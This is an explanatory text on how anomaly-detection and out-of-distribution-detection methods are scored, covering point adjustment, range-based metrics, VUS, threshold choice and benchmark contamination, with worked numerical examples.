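Many anomalies in a stream last for a while and then end. Suppose the food app's engineer records the server's response time every minute, and a fault slows the server from minute 101 to minute 110. Delay is the main concern when a change is lasting, but because this slowdown ends, an alarm for it can also be too short or too long.

The simplest method treats each minute as a separate case and computes precision, recall and their harmonic mean,

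F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Under this method, an alarm from minute 96 to minute 100 scores zero, as it would if it came a week earlier. An alarm from minute 106 to minute 115 has a precision and a recall of 0.5. Yet both alarms would have sent the engineer to the right problem. The labels are also less exact than the scoring assumes. As Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, annotators disagree about where an anomaly begins and ends, and many detectors react slightly before or after it fully unfolds.

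Scoring by the minute also gives long anomalies more weight than short ones. In an example from *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Huet, Navarro and Rossi, 2022), one set of alarms comes close to every anomaly but has a precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.09. Another set finds only one anomaly, a long one, and has a precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.91.

### Point adjustment

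For years, most papers scored these anomalies with *point adjustment*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator counts every point in that stretch as flagged, then computes precision and recall as usual. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the data and find the rest of the anomaly.

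A detector that flags points at random can score very well this way. Suppose the engineer has 100,000 minutes of data with 50 outages of 100 minutes each, so 5% of the minutes are anomalous. A detector that flags 1% of the minutes at random will flag about 50 minutes inside outages and 950 outside. Counted minute by minute, its precision is 0.05 and its recall is 0.01, for an F1 of 0.02.

The chance that the detector misses all 100 minutes of an outage is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, so it flags at least one minute in about 63% of the outages. Point adjustment therefore raises its correctly flagged minutes from 50 to about 3,170 and leaves the 950 falsely flagged minutes unchanged. Precision rises to 3,170/4,120, or 0.77, and recall to 0.63, for an F1 of 0.70. A detector that flagged half of the outages from start to finish, with no false alarms, would score lower, with an F1 of 0.67.

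The result depends heavily on how long the anomalies last. If the outages still made up 5% of the data, the random detector's adjusted F1 would be 0.15 with 10-minute outages and 0.91 with 500-minute outages.

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim and colleagues found that with point adjustment, a random score could match or beat the best published detectors on real benchmarks. This made much of the field's apparent progress doubtful. Point adjustment also raises the scores of detectors that have some skill. In an illustration from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

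### Repairs to point adjustment

Several repairs keep the idea that one alarm can be enough but make the credit harder to earn:

- *PA%K*, from Kim and colleagues, adjusts a stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it.
- *k-delay adjustment*, which *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) uses, gives credit only if an alarm comes soon after the anomaly starts.
- Event-wise adjustment, from the same benchmark, counts each stretch once, however long it is.
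- The *composite F-score*, which *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends when one warning during an anomaly is sufficient, combines the share of stretches detected with ordinary point-wise precision.

All of them work against the random detector:

| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each minute separately | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
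| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| k-delay, first 5 minutes | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Event-wise | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Composite | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

PA%K can be too strict. A detector that raises a clear alarm for the first 10 minutes of a 100-minute outage, then stops, gets no adjustment at K = 20, although the engineer already knows about the problem. The score also depends on the choice of K, so *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) computes F1 for a range of K and reports the area under the resulting curve. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) argues that PA%K underestimates some detectors, and proposes a version of point adjustment that gives less credit the later the first alarm comes.

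### Range-based precision and recall

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, redefined precision and recall for whole stretches, or ranges. Each anomaly gets a recall score between 0 and 1, and the average over anomalies is the recall of the detector, so a long outage counts no more than a short one. The score for one anomaly is

recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × cardinality × overlap.

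*Existence* is 1 if the detector flags any part of the anomaly. *Overlap* is the share of the anomaly that the detector flags, and it can weight some positions more than others. *Cardinality* is a penalty for covering one anomaly with several separate alarms. The user chooses α, the position weights, the penalty and how overlap is measured. By default, α is 0, all positions count equally and there is no penalty.

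The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a detector flags four minutes of the ten-minute outage:

| Setting | Recall for this outage |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.40 |
| Early minutes weigh more (10, 9, …, 1), first four flagged | 0.62 |
| Late minutes weigh more (1, 2, …, 10), first four flagged | 0.18 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Two separate alarms, with a penalty of one half | 0.20 |

This flexibility helps an engineer who knows what the application needs, but it also lets researchers who compare detectors in a paper choose among several settings after seeing the results.

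Precision is the average over alarms of the share of each alarm that falls inside an anomaly. It doesn't measure how much of an anomaly the detector flags or how early. In examples from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), precision is 1 whether the detector flags one or two of three anomalous points, and whether it flags the beginning of an anomaly or a later part. Recall has to capture these differences, but with the default weights it ignores timing too. Precision is also undefined for a detector that raises no alarm (*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, 2024).

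A more serious problem is that each alarm counts equally, however long it is. Huet and colleagues show that a program can exploit this to get both high precision and high recall. Suppose 10,000 minutes contain five outages of 100 minutes each, and the program is given only the time of the first. It raises 49 separate one-minute alarms during that outage and one long alarm on each side of it, flagging over 99% of all minutes. The 49 short alarms have perfect precision and outnumber the two long ones, so precision averaged over the alarms is 0.96. Recall is 0.90, because the alarms cover about half of the first outage and all of the other four. Even with a penalty for fragmented alarms, recall drops only to 0.80. Nobody would design a detector this way in good faith, but one that switches on and off during anomalies gets some of the same benefit.

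### The Numenta score

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, by Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, was designed to reward early alarms. Each labelled anomaly sits at the centre of a window, and the windows in a file together cover 10% of it. Only the first alarm in a window counts. If *y* runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at its end, the credit for an alarm is

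credit = 2 / (1 + e^(5*y*)) − 1.

An alarm at the start of the window scores 0.99, one in the middle 0.85, one three quarters of the way through 0.55, and one at the end 0. Alarms outside the windows and missed windows lower the total. The total is rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 100 and one that raises no alarms gets 0.

The weights come in three profiles, a standard one and two that punish false alarms or misses more heavily. In a worked example with the standard profile, a detector raises one early alarm in a window, two false alarms far from it and one shortly after it. Its score is

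1.00 − 0.11 × (1 + 1 + 0.81) = 0.69.

About nine false alarms therefore cancel out one early detection. That ratio may be acceptable for an expensive industrial machine, but not for a team that watches hundreds of servers, so Lavin and Ahmad provide the other profiles and let users set their own weights.

The wide windows can make an alarm look more useful than it is. In a file of 10,000 minutes with two outages, each window is 500 minutes long, so an alarm four hours before an outage earns almost full credit. That alarm could be an early sign of trouble or a coincidence, and it scores the same either way. Lavin and Ahmad tried windows covering 5% to 20% of a file and found that the final score hardly changed.

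Because the credit falls so slowly at first, the score is also not very sensitive to timing within an anomaly. Tatbul and colleagues compared artificial alarms at the front of each anomaly with equally long ones at the back. The Numenta scores were 0.67 and 0.63, while range-based F1 with extra weight on early points was 0.42 and 0.11. On records of taxi traffic in New York, the Numenta score strongly favoured a detector that missed one of the three anomalies entirely. They also cite criticism that the score has no lower bound and contains arbitrary constants. (Numenta makes one of the detectors that it tests in the benchmark, though the code and data are public.)

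### Affiliation metrics

Huet and colleagues wanted a measure that gives credit for near misses and has no parameters. They divide the timeline into one zone per anomaly, assigning each minute to the nearest anomaly. Within each zone, they base precision on the average distance in time from the flagged minutes to the anomaly, and recall on the average distance from the anomalous minutes to the nearest flagged minute. If 80% of the flagged time lies inside the anomaly and the rest is 90 seconds away on average, the average distance used for precision is 18 seconds.

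They then convert each distance into a probability by comparing it with the distance for a random position in the zone. A flagged minute gets a high precision score if few random positions would be closer to the anomaly. The final precision and recall are averages over zones.

A distance is easy to understand, and anyone can check which anomaly caused a low score. But the conversion makes the result depend on the size of the zone. Suppose a ten-minute outage lies in the middle of a zone of 1,000 minutes, and the only alarm comes 40 minutes after it ends. Only 9% of the zone lies within 40 minutes of the outage, so precision is about 0.91. Recall is about the same. In a zone of 200 minutes, both would be about 0.55. The same miss therefore scores higher when anomalies are rarer, because their zones are larger.

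Random alarms also score much higher than most readers would expect. A random alarm has about an even chance of being closer to the anomaly than another random position, so precision is about 0.5. If the alarms are scattered over the whole zone, every anomalous minute will have one nearby, so recall is close to 1. That gives an F1 of about 0.67. Huet and colleagues intend the random score as the baseline, but many papers print only the F1, and a reader who forgets the baseline could mistake 0.70 for a good result.

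### Volume under the surface

All the measures so far need a threshold. *Volume under the surface* (VUS) instead extends AUROC and AUPR, which cover every threshold, to anomalies with blurred edges. Sylligardos and colleagues describe the calculation in detail:

1. Add a buffer of *b* points on each side of every anomaly. A flagged point in the buffer, at distance *d* from the anomaly, counts as √(1 − *d*/2*b*) of a true positive.
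2. For each threshold, compute precision and recall with these fractional labels, and multiply recall by the share of anomalies that the detector hits at least once.
3. Compute the area under the precision-recall curve.
4. Repeat for every buffer length from 0 to a maximum *L*, and average the areas.

The result is VUS-PR. Using the ROC curve instead gives VUS-ROC. With a buffer of 20 minutes, an alarm 10 minutes early counts as 0.87 of a true positive, one 20 minutes early as 0.71, and one 21 minutes early as zero. Averaging over buffer lengths smooths out the drop from 0.71 to zero.

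In *VUS*, Boniol, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compared VUS and their single-buffer versions of it with nine older measures, using 10 detectors on 900 labelled series from 10 datasets. They tested how much each measure changed when they moved the threshold, shifted the scores in time, added noise or changed the proportion of anomalies. Measures that cover all thresholds were the most stable. Even ordinary AUROC and AUPR, which ignore the order of the points, did better than range-based F1, because moving the threshold changed F1 so much. They conclude that VUS-ROC and VUS-PR are the most reliable.

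Boniol and colleagues also tested whether each measure separates accurate detectors from inaccurate ones, since a measure that always gave 0.5 would be perfectly stable but could not do this. A measure should ignore a shift in time if the labels are imprecise, but not if an engineer needs to know about an outage within a minute.

VUS is not quite parameter-free, although they call it that, because the user still chooses *L*. Sylligardos and colleagues gave every point a random score and found an average VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. A wider buffer makes more of the timeline count as anomalous, so a random detector is right more often. VUS-PR values are therefore comparable only if *L* is the same.

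### TSB-AD's choice of VUS-PR

TSB-AD, a large benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos published in 2024, uses VUS-PR as its main measure. It contains 1,070 manually inspected series from 40 datasets, with separate data for tuning and testing, according to *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, 2026). *LEAP* argues for VUS-PR over the alternatives because point-wise measures penalize an alarm just outside the label, while point adjustment credits a whole event after one hit. VUS-PR avoids both extremes without relying on a single threshold or buffer. Because it is based on precision, it also reflects how rare anomalous points are.

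Some well-known detectors scored poorly on this benchmark. On series with several sensors, the two most cited detectors based on transformers, a type of neural network, had a VUS-PR of 0.12 and 0.09. Isolation Forest, a much simpler method from 2008, reached 0.20, and a plain convolutional network that forecasts the next values reached 0.31. Earlier papers on transformer detectors often used both point adjustment and flawed datasets, so the change of metric probably explains only part of the difference from their results.

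Liu and Paparrizos are also among the authors of the 2025 paper on VUS, so their choice is not independent support for it.

### Faster and adaptive VUS

VUS is slow because it repeats the calculation for every combination of threshold and buffer. Sylligardos and colleagues needed 7 hours and 38 minutes to score 32 detectors on 870 series from TSB-AD. Boniol and colleagues had already made it up to 10 times faster by recalculating only the parts of the series that a buffer affects. The new program, FastVUS, processes all buffers together and is 76 times as fast as the original on average, with identical results. A version for graphics processors is 304 times as fast, with an error of at most 0.005. These speedups make VUS practical for studies with many detectors.

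A second proposal, AutoVUS, changes the measure itself. For each anomaly and detector, it uses the buffer length that gives the largest gain over a random score. The random detector that had a VUS-PR of 0.16 gets 0.04. In one example, the detector LOF reacts only near the three anomalies, while SAND fluctuates throughout the series and raises a false alarm. SAND has a slightly higher AUPR (0.225 against 0.198), and the two have similar ordinary VUS-PR scores (0.61 and 0.69). Under AutoVUS, LOF scores 0.605 and SAND 0.261.

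That order is right, but the buffer now depends on the detector's output. A detector that is consistently ten minutes late gets a longer buffer than a punctual one, to suit its delay. An engineer who cares about those ten minutes should look at the chosen buffers as well as the score. So far, the only evidence for AutoVUS comes from its inventors.

### Random detectors against the newer measures

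The same was true of most of the other replacements for point adjustment until *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with detectors that have no skill, including random noise, random walks and regularly spaced spikes. Lyu ran these detectors on 250 series with one anomaly each and counted how often they reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors. The table shows the share of series on which this happened with one random attempt, and with the best of 10 or 41 attempts.

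| Measure | Median score of one attempt | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Range-based F1 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Point adjustment is far easier to fool in a single attempt than any of these measures. The affiliation F1 of 0.68 is close to the 0.67 expected from scattered random alarms.

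The best-of-41 column reports only the best result from 41 random attempts. VUS-ROC rises a lot because each series has only one anomaly, and a random score can easily happen to be high there. VUS-PR barely rises because anomalous points make up about 0.3% of a typical series, so even a lucky random score flags far more normal points than anomalous ones. On the Numenta data, where anomalies are more common, the best of 41 attempts matched the real detectors on 25% of series even by VUS-PR.

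I think the last two columns overstate the danger in practice. Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series, whereas a researcher who tries 41 random seeds would normally report one seed for the whole benchmark. A seed that is lucky on one series is unlikely to be lucky on the other 249, so the average would rise much less. The single-attempt column and the median scores are more informative. They show, for instance, that chance is roughly 0.60 for VUS-ROC in this set-up, not the 0.50 many readers would assume.

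Lyu also shifted the true labels in time and scored them as if they were a detector's output. With affiliation F1, the labels still got at least 90% of the best real detector's score when they were shifted by four times the anomaly's length. The same was true for shifts of twice the length with VUS-ROC, and half the length with VUS-PR and range-based F1.

### Thresholds chosen with the test labels

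F1 depends on the threshold. Lyu describes the standard practice in this field as reporting *best F1*, the highest F1 among many thresholds tried on the test data. An engineer cannot choose a threshold this way for next month's outages, because computing F1 requires labels that do not exist yet.

Suppose 5% of minutes are anomalous. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for normal minutes and mean 2 for anomalous ones. A threshold of 2 gives an F1 of 0.52, which is about the best possible. Then a server update raises every score by 1. With the old threshold, F1 drops to 0.35, but an evaluator who chooses the threshold using the new labels will move it to 3 and report 0.52 again. Like AUROC, best F1 therefore does not reveal when a threshold carried over from earlier data has failed, even though it looks like a measure of actual decisions.

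Best F1 also raises the scores of detectors with no skill. Flagging every minute gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05, so any detector can reach an F1 of 0.095 if the evaluator lowers the threshold far enough. The random detector above had an F1 of only 0.02. With point adjustment, choosing the best share of minutes to flag (about 2%) raises its F1 from 0.70 to 0.77. On a small test set, the highest of many F1 values is also partly due to luck, and more so if the evaluator picks a new threshold for each series.

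Lyu instead let each detector flag exactly as many points as were anomalous. Random detectors then reached the 90% mark by affiliation F1 on 66% of series rather than 98%, still with the best of 41 attempts. This rule also uses the labels, but only to count the anomalous points.

A common way to set the threshold without labels is to use the mean of the scores plus three standard deviations. *RATFM* (Maru and Sato, 2025) uses this rule for F1, reports VUS as well, and rejects point adjustment because it leads to unrealistically high recall. The rule adapts when all scores rise together, but it needs the test scores in advance, and the anomalies push the threshold up. In the server example, the threshold is about 3.4. The detector then finds only 8% of the anomalous minutes and has an F1 of 0.16, although it could reach 0.52 with a better threshold.

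The paper on diffusion models chooses the threshold on a validation set and applies it unchanged to the test data, which is closer to what an engineer could do. This requires some labelled anomalies in the validation set, and the result depends on how closely later anomalies resemble them.

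## How much do the test data decide the score?

AUROC compares a detector's scores on two sets of data, so it can change when only the data change. If the food app's engineer tests the same detector on selfies and then on photographs of pet food, the second AUROC may well be much lower. Mistakes in the test data and the way a paper averages its results can also raise or lower a score.

### Normal images in the OOD set

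Suppose the engineer uses 1,000 holiday photographs as OOD test data without noticing that half of them show dishes the app knows. A perfect detector gives those 500 the same scores as any other food. Its AUROC is 0.5 on that half and 1 on the other, so the result is 0.75. More generally, if a share *c* of the OOD set is really normal and the detector scores it that way,

measured AUROC = (1 − *c*) × true AUROC + *c*/2.

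With *c* = 0.5, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 score 0.725 and 0.675, so the gap between them halves. The effect on FPR95 is larger. With OOD inputs as the positives, the perfect detector has to flag 950 of the 1,000 photographs, including 450 of the 500 food pictures. The threshold needed to do this also flags 90% of the ordinary food photographs, so FPR95 is 90%. With ID inputs as the positives, FPR95 is 47.5%.

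Real benchmarks have had this much contamination. Classifiers trained on ImageNet sort photographs into a thousand classes, and researchers test OOD detectors for these classifiers on a small number of datasets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports severe problems in most of these datasets. In some, more than half the images contained an object from one of the thousand classes.

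The formula assumes that a detector scores such images as normal. Some detectors may still flag an image with a familiar object in one corner, and the benchmark counts that as correct. Contamination can therefore change the ranking of detectors as well as compress their scores. As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, an OOD dataset in which they checked every image for ID objects.

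### A trained class in the OOD set

A different mistake can push AUROC below chance. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors on a classifier of scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class. One detector measures how the classifier's internal signals change when parts of the network are switched off. Its AUROC was 0.326, meaning that when a memo was paired with a normal document, it rated the memo as more unusual only about a third of the time.

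The classifier's training data included memos, and so did the normal data used to fit the detector. The detector was right to treat them as familiar, and the evaluation counted this as failure. Balachandran had reported the poor result in an earlier audit before finding the cause. Removing the memos and retraining the classifier changed the AUROCs of all three detectors:

| | Perturbation detector | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Classifier trained on OOD labels |
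|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos removed | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The perturbation detector reached an AUROC of 0.936 with the old classifier when the OOD class was advertisements, which the classifier had never seen, so the detector itself had already been working.

The last column of the table suggests a test for this kind of leak. The document classifier has learned to tell memos from other documents, so a simple classifier given the labels can separate them perfectly, while detectors fitted only on normal data cannot. Balachandran suspects a leak when the labelled classifier's AUROC is close to 1 and the best detector's is below 0.65. The pattern is different for a class that is new but hard to detect, such as newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60 but the labelled classifier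 reached only 0.882.

The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases, although many of these cases share the same four image classifiers. Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a pair that is hard but has no leak. Taking OOD images from a separate dataset, as is usual, therefore seems to avoid leaks. The risk is greater for people who divide one dataset into ID and OOD classes, but they can compare the OOD classes directly with the list of training classes.

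The test doesn't cover the contamination in ImageNet benchmarks, where normal objects appear in the OOD images, so an evaluator has to check for that as well.

### Near and far OOD

Even with clean data, some OOD images are harder to detect than others. In benchmarks, a dataset is *near-OOD* if its classes resemble the normal ones and *far-OOD* if they don't. When CIFAR-100 is the normal data, *OpenOOD v1.5* treats CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as near, and handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and photographs of places as far.

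Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, ran several detectors on these groups with six classifiers for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. Two of the detectors show how much the grouping matters. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed on features rescaled to equal length. The figures are average AUROCs in percent:

| | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
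|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 78.1 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 75.4 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 92.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the largest-probability detector wins on near-OOD data and loses on far-OOD data. It also scores slightly worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, although the far ones are supposed to be easier to detect. "Near" and "far" reflect how similar the benchmark's builders judged the classes to be, and a detector may use quite different features.

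Whether a dataset counts as near or far can also depend on what the classifier was trained on. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted datasets into near, mid and far groups by measured distance instead of the builders' judgment. They measured the distances with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Images of house numbers were in the mid group for classifiers trained on either CIFAR dataset, but in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet.

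With these groups, the best detectors for convolutional networks changed as the OOD data became more distant. Scores based on the margin between the top classes did best on the near group, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive further away. Other kinds of score did best for vision transformers. The choice of detector may therefore depend on whether an engineer expects unfamiliar noodle dishes or selfies.

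### Averaging over unequal datasets

Many papers reduce the results for several OOD datasets to one average. *MDSEns*, a version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers of the network, shows how much an average can hide. *RankOOD* (2025) lists these AUROCs, in percent, for detectors on CIFAR-100:

| | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | Average | Average without MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
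| Largest probability | 76.1 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| ODIN | 83.8 | 74.5 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| MDSEns | 98.2 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 42.3 | 66.0 | 55.3 |

MDSEns has a mediocre average of 66.0, but it is nearly perfect on handwritten digits and worse than chance on photographs of places. ODIN has a higher average than the largest-probability detector, but leaving out the digits reverses the order. A car's camera will record many unfamiliar places and few isolated digits, so that reversal could matter to an engineer.

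No detector is best on every dataset, so the choice of average can affect which one ranks first. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared leading detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others.

Papers can also average the same results in different ways. For CIFAR-100, the mean over all six datasets puts Mahalanobis++ 3.3 points ahead of the largest-probability detector. Averaging the near and far groups separately, then averaging those two means, reduces the lead to 1.8 points, because the two near datasets together now count as much as the four far ones.

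A third method pools the OOD images from all the datasets. If every dataset is scored against the same normal images, the pooled AUROC is the average of the datasets' AUROCs, weighted by their number of OOD images. SSB-hard, one of the five OOD datasets for ImageNet, has 49,000 images, or 55.6% of the total. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on SSB-hard and 0.90 on each of the other four, the plain mean is 0.86 and the pooled AUROC is 0.79.

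The same choice comes up within a single dataset, NINCO. Its builders average the results over its 64 classes. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, pooling the 5,879 images instead gives slightly different figures.

### Detectors that recognize the dataset

Some methods use sample OOD images both to build the detector and to test it. Liang and colleagues, for example, chose ODIN's settings this way. The usual safeguard is to fit and test on different images. But if the engineer fits a detector on selfies from one website, it may learn to recognize that site's image compression. It will then do well on new selfies from the site but may do badly on screenshots.

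Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed using three datasets: one for normal data, one for the outliers used in fitting and one for the outliers used in testing. With this method, they found that the detectors of the time were too inaccurate to rely on for realistic images.

Lee and Kang measured how much a detector gains from having seen the test dataset during fitting. They divided every OOD dataset into two halves and scored each detector on the second half of dataset *t* in two ways:

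- *w*(*t*) is the AUROC after fitting on the first half of the same dataset.
- *h*(*t*) is the AUROC after fitting on the first halves of all the *other* OOD datasets.

They call the average of *w*(*t*) − *h*(*t*) the *inflation*. The normal data and test images are the same both times, so the difference comes only from which OOD dataset was used to fit the detector.

One of the detectors was a linear classifier that used all of the network's internal features. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 98.91% when it had seen the test dataset and 91.65% when it had not. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 94.51% and 74.70%.

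The gap is easier to appreciate at an operating point. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector misses when it flags 5% of normal images:

| What the researchers fitted on OOD data | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.70 | 41.70 | 72.72 | 72.72 |
| One constant | 38.73 | 40.75 | 69.80 | 73.22 |
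| Linear classifier on 13 summary scores | 32.95 | 38.80 | 63.87 | 74.63 |
| Linear classifier on all features | 4.98 | 35.32 | 26.20 | 79.84 |

On ImageNet, the last detector misses about one OOD image in twenty when it is fitted in the usual way, but more than one in three when the test dataset is new. It still beats the detector with no fitting on new datasets, so some of what it learned applies to them. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse than the unfitted one when the test dataset is new.

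Ordinary overfitting explains little of this inflation. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear classifier on 13 summary scores with ever larger networks, up to about 540,000 parameters, the inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points of AUROC. The detector's inputs mattered more. Each image has a distance to every known class, and a detector that receives these distances in a fixed order can learn that images from one OOD dataset tend to lie near a particular class. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest keeps the values but hides which class each belongs to. This reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

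For linear detectors, a formula gives the size of the effect. Let *d*′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), which is the gap between the average OOD score and the average normal score in standard deviations, if both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread. Then

*d*′(dataset seen) − *d*′(dataset held out) = *L* × (1 − cos θ).

*L* is the distance in feature space from the average normal image to the average image of the test dataset. θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the other OOD datasets. If *L* is 3 and cos θ is 0.5, *d*′ falls from 3 to 1.5, and AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86. If all OOD datasets lay in the same direction, cos θ would be 1 and there would be no inflation. Across 274 combinations of classifier and detector input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

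This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that the best feature directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. It doesn't mean that most published AUROCs are 7 or 20 points too high, because the common practice is to tune a single constant on one validation dataset, and Lee and Kang found no inflation from that on either benchmark. That dataset is also one of the benchmark's test sets, however, so the validation and test data are not fully separate. The problem is serious for papers that use OOD data to combine many scores or features and present the result as an achievable gain. Fitting on more OOD datasets reduced the inflation but did not remove it, and the study covers only two benchmarks.

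### Shift that comes in degrees

Every method so far needs a decision about which images are OOD. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this decision to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. In the same way, a benchmark may treat "African elephant" as a normal class and "African bush elephant" as OOD. Labels are also incomplete. A photograph labelled "athlete", an OOD class, may also show a T-shirt, which is a normal class.

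Long and colleagues measure how far each image is from the normal data instead of deciding where OOD begins. They divide CLIP's representation of an image into a semantic part (what it shows) and a covariate part (its style and conditions). For each part, the shift is the distance to the closest ImageNet image. They sort images from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, and test detectors on each combination that has enough images.

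Two measures summarize how a detector's performance changes from level 1 to level *n*. If *x*ᵢ is the AUROC at level *i*, *x̄* is the average AUROC and *ī* = (*n* + 1)/2 is the middle level, then

correlation = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*i* − *ī*) / √[ Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*i* − *ī*)² ]

sensitivity = | Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*i* − *ī*) / Σ(*i* − *ī*)² |.

Correlation shows how steadily AUROC rises or falls with the shift. Sensitivity is the slope of the best straight line through the results, without its sign, so it gives the change in AUROC per level. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 classifier:

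| Detector | Correlation, semantic | Correlation, covariate | Sensitivity, semantic | Sensitivity, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | −0.93 | 6.64 | 2.18 |
| Largest probability | 0.97 | −0.96 | 5.59 | 1.95 |
| ODIN | 0.97 | −0.63 | 5.26 | 0.46 |
| GradNorm | 0.91 | −0.49 | 1.27 | 0.56 |

The largest-probability detector's slope is 5.59 AUROC points per step, or about 39 points over seven steps. Long and colleagues found that AUROC rose by nearly 40 points for most detectors between the smallest and largest semantic shifts. A benchmark builder can therefore change most detectors' AUROC widely by choosing images from different levels. The AUROC of GradNorm, which uses the classifier's gradients, changed much less, perhaps because GradNorm relies on details that CLIP doesn't capture.

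Long and colleagues consider high semantic sensitivity and low covariate sensitivity signs of a good detector. The second preference makes sense if the app should accept familiar dishes in dim light. The first can favour the wrong detector, as this made-up example with four levels of semantic shift shows:

| | New noodle dish | Pet food | House plant | Selfie | Correlation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
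| Detector H | 55 | 65 | 85 | 95 | 0.99 | 14 |
| Detector I | 90 | 91 | 93 | 94 | 0.99 | 1.4 |

Detector I is far better than H at the three smaller shifts and only one point worse at the largest, but H has ten times the sensitivity. The AUROCs at each level are more useful than the slope.

The results also depend on the range of styles in the test data. In ImageNet-21K, covariate shift made OOD images harder to detect for almost every detector. Long and colleagues then generated images in more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, and for many detectors the correlation between covariate shift and ease of detection became positive. These styles were unusual enough to raise the score themselves, so a detector can get credit for detecting a new class when it is responding only to the style.

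### Objects that never get a score

In object detection, the hardest cases can drop out of the test data before scoring begins. A self-driving car's program first draws boxes around the objects it recognizes, and an OOD detector then scores each box. If the program draws no box around a camel on the road, the OOD detector has nothing to score, so the camel doesn't count as a miss in AUROC or FPR95.

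Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, counted how often this happens in the standard benchmark. A program trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one OOD dataset, so published scores for that dataset describe only the other 41%. If an OOD detector flagged a box in 95% of those images, it would raise an alarm on about 39% of the whole dataset.

An alarm may also have little to do with the unknown object. If the program overlooks the camel but draws a box labelled "car" around a rock, flagging the rock counts as a success. The OOD images also contained objects from the normal classes, including people and dining tables, which meant that correct boxes counted as errors. Montoya and colleagues removed those images, sorted the rest by similarity to the normal classes, and added four measures that need the true location of every unknown object.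 Two of them show how many unknown objects the system finds or mislabels:

- *Unknown recall* is the share of unknown objects that the system finds and flags as unknown.
- *Normalized open-set error* is the share of unknown objects that the system finds but labels as a normal class.

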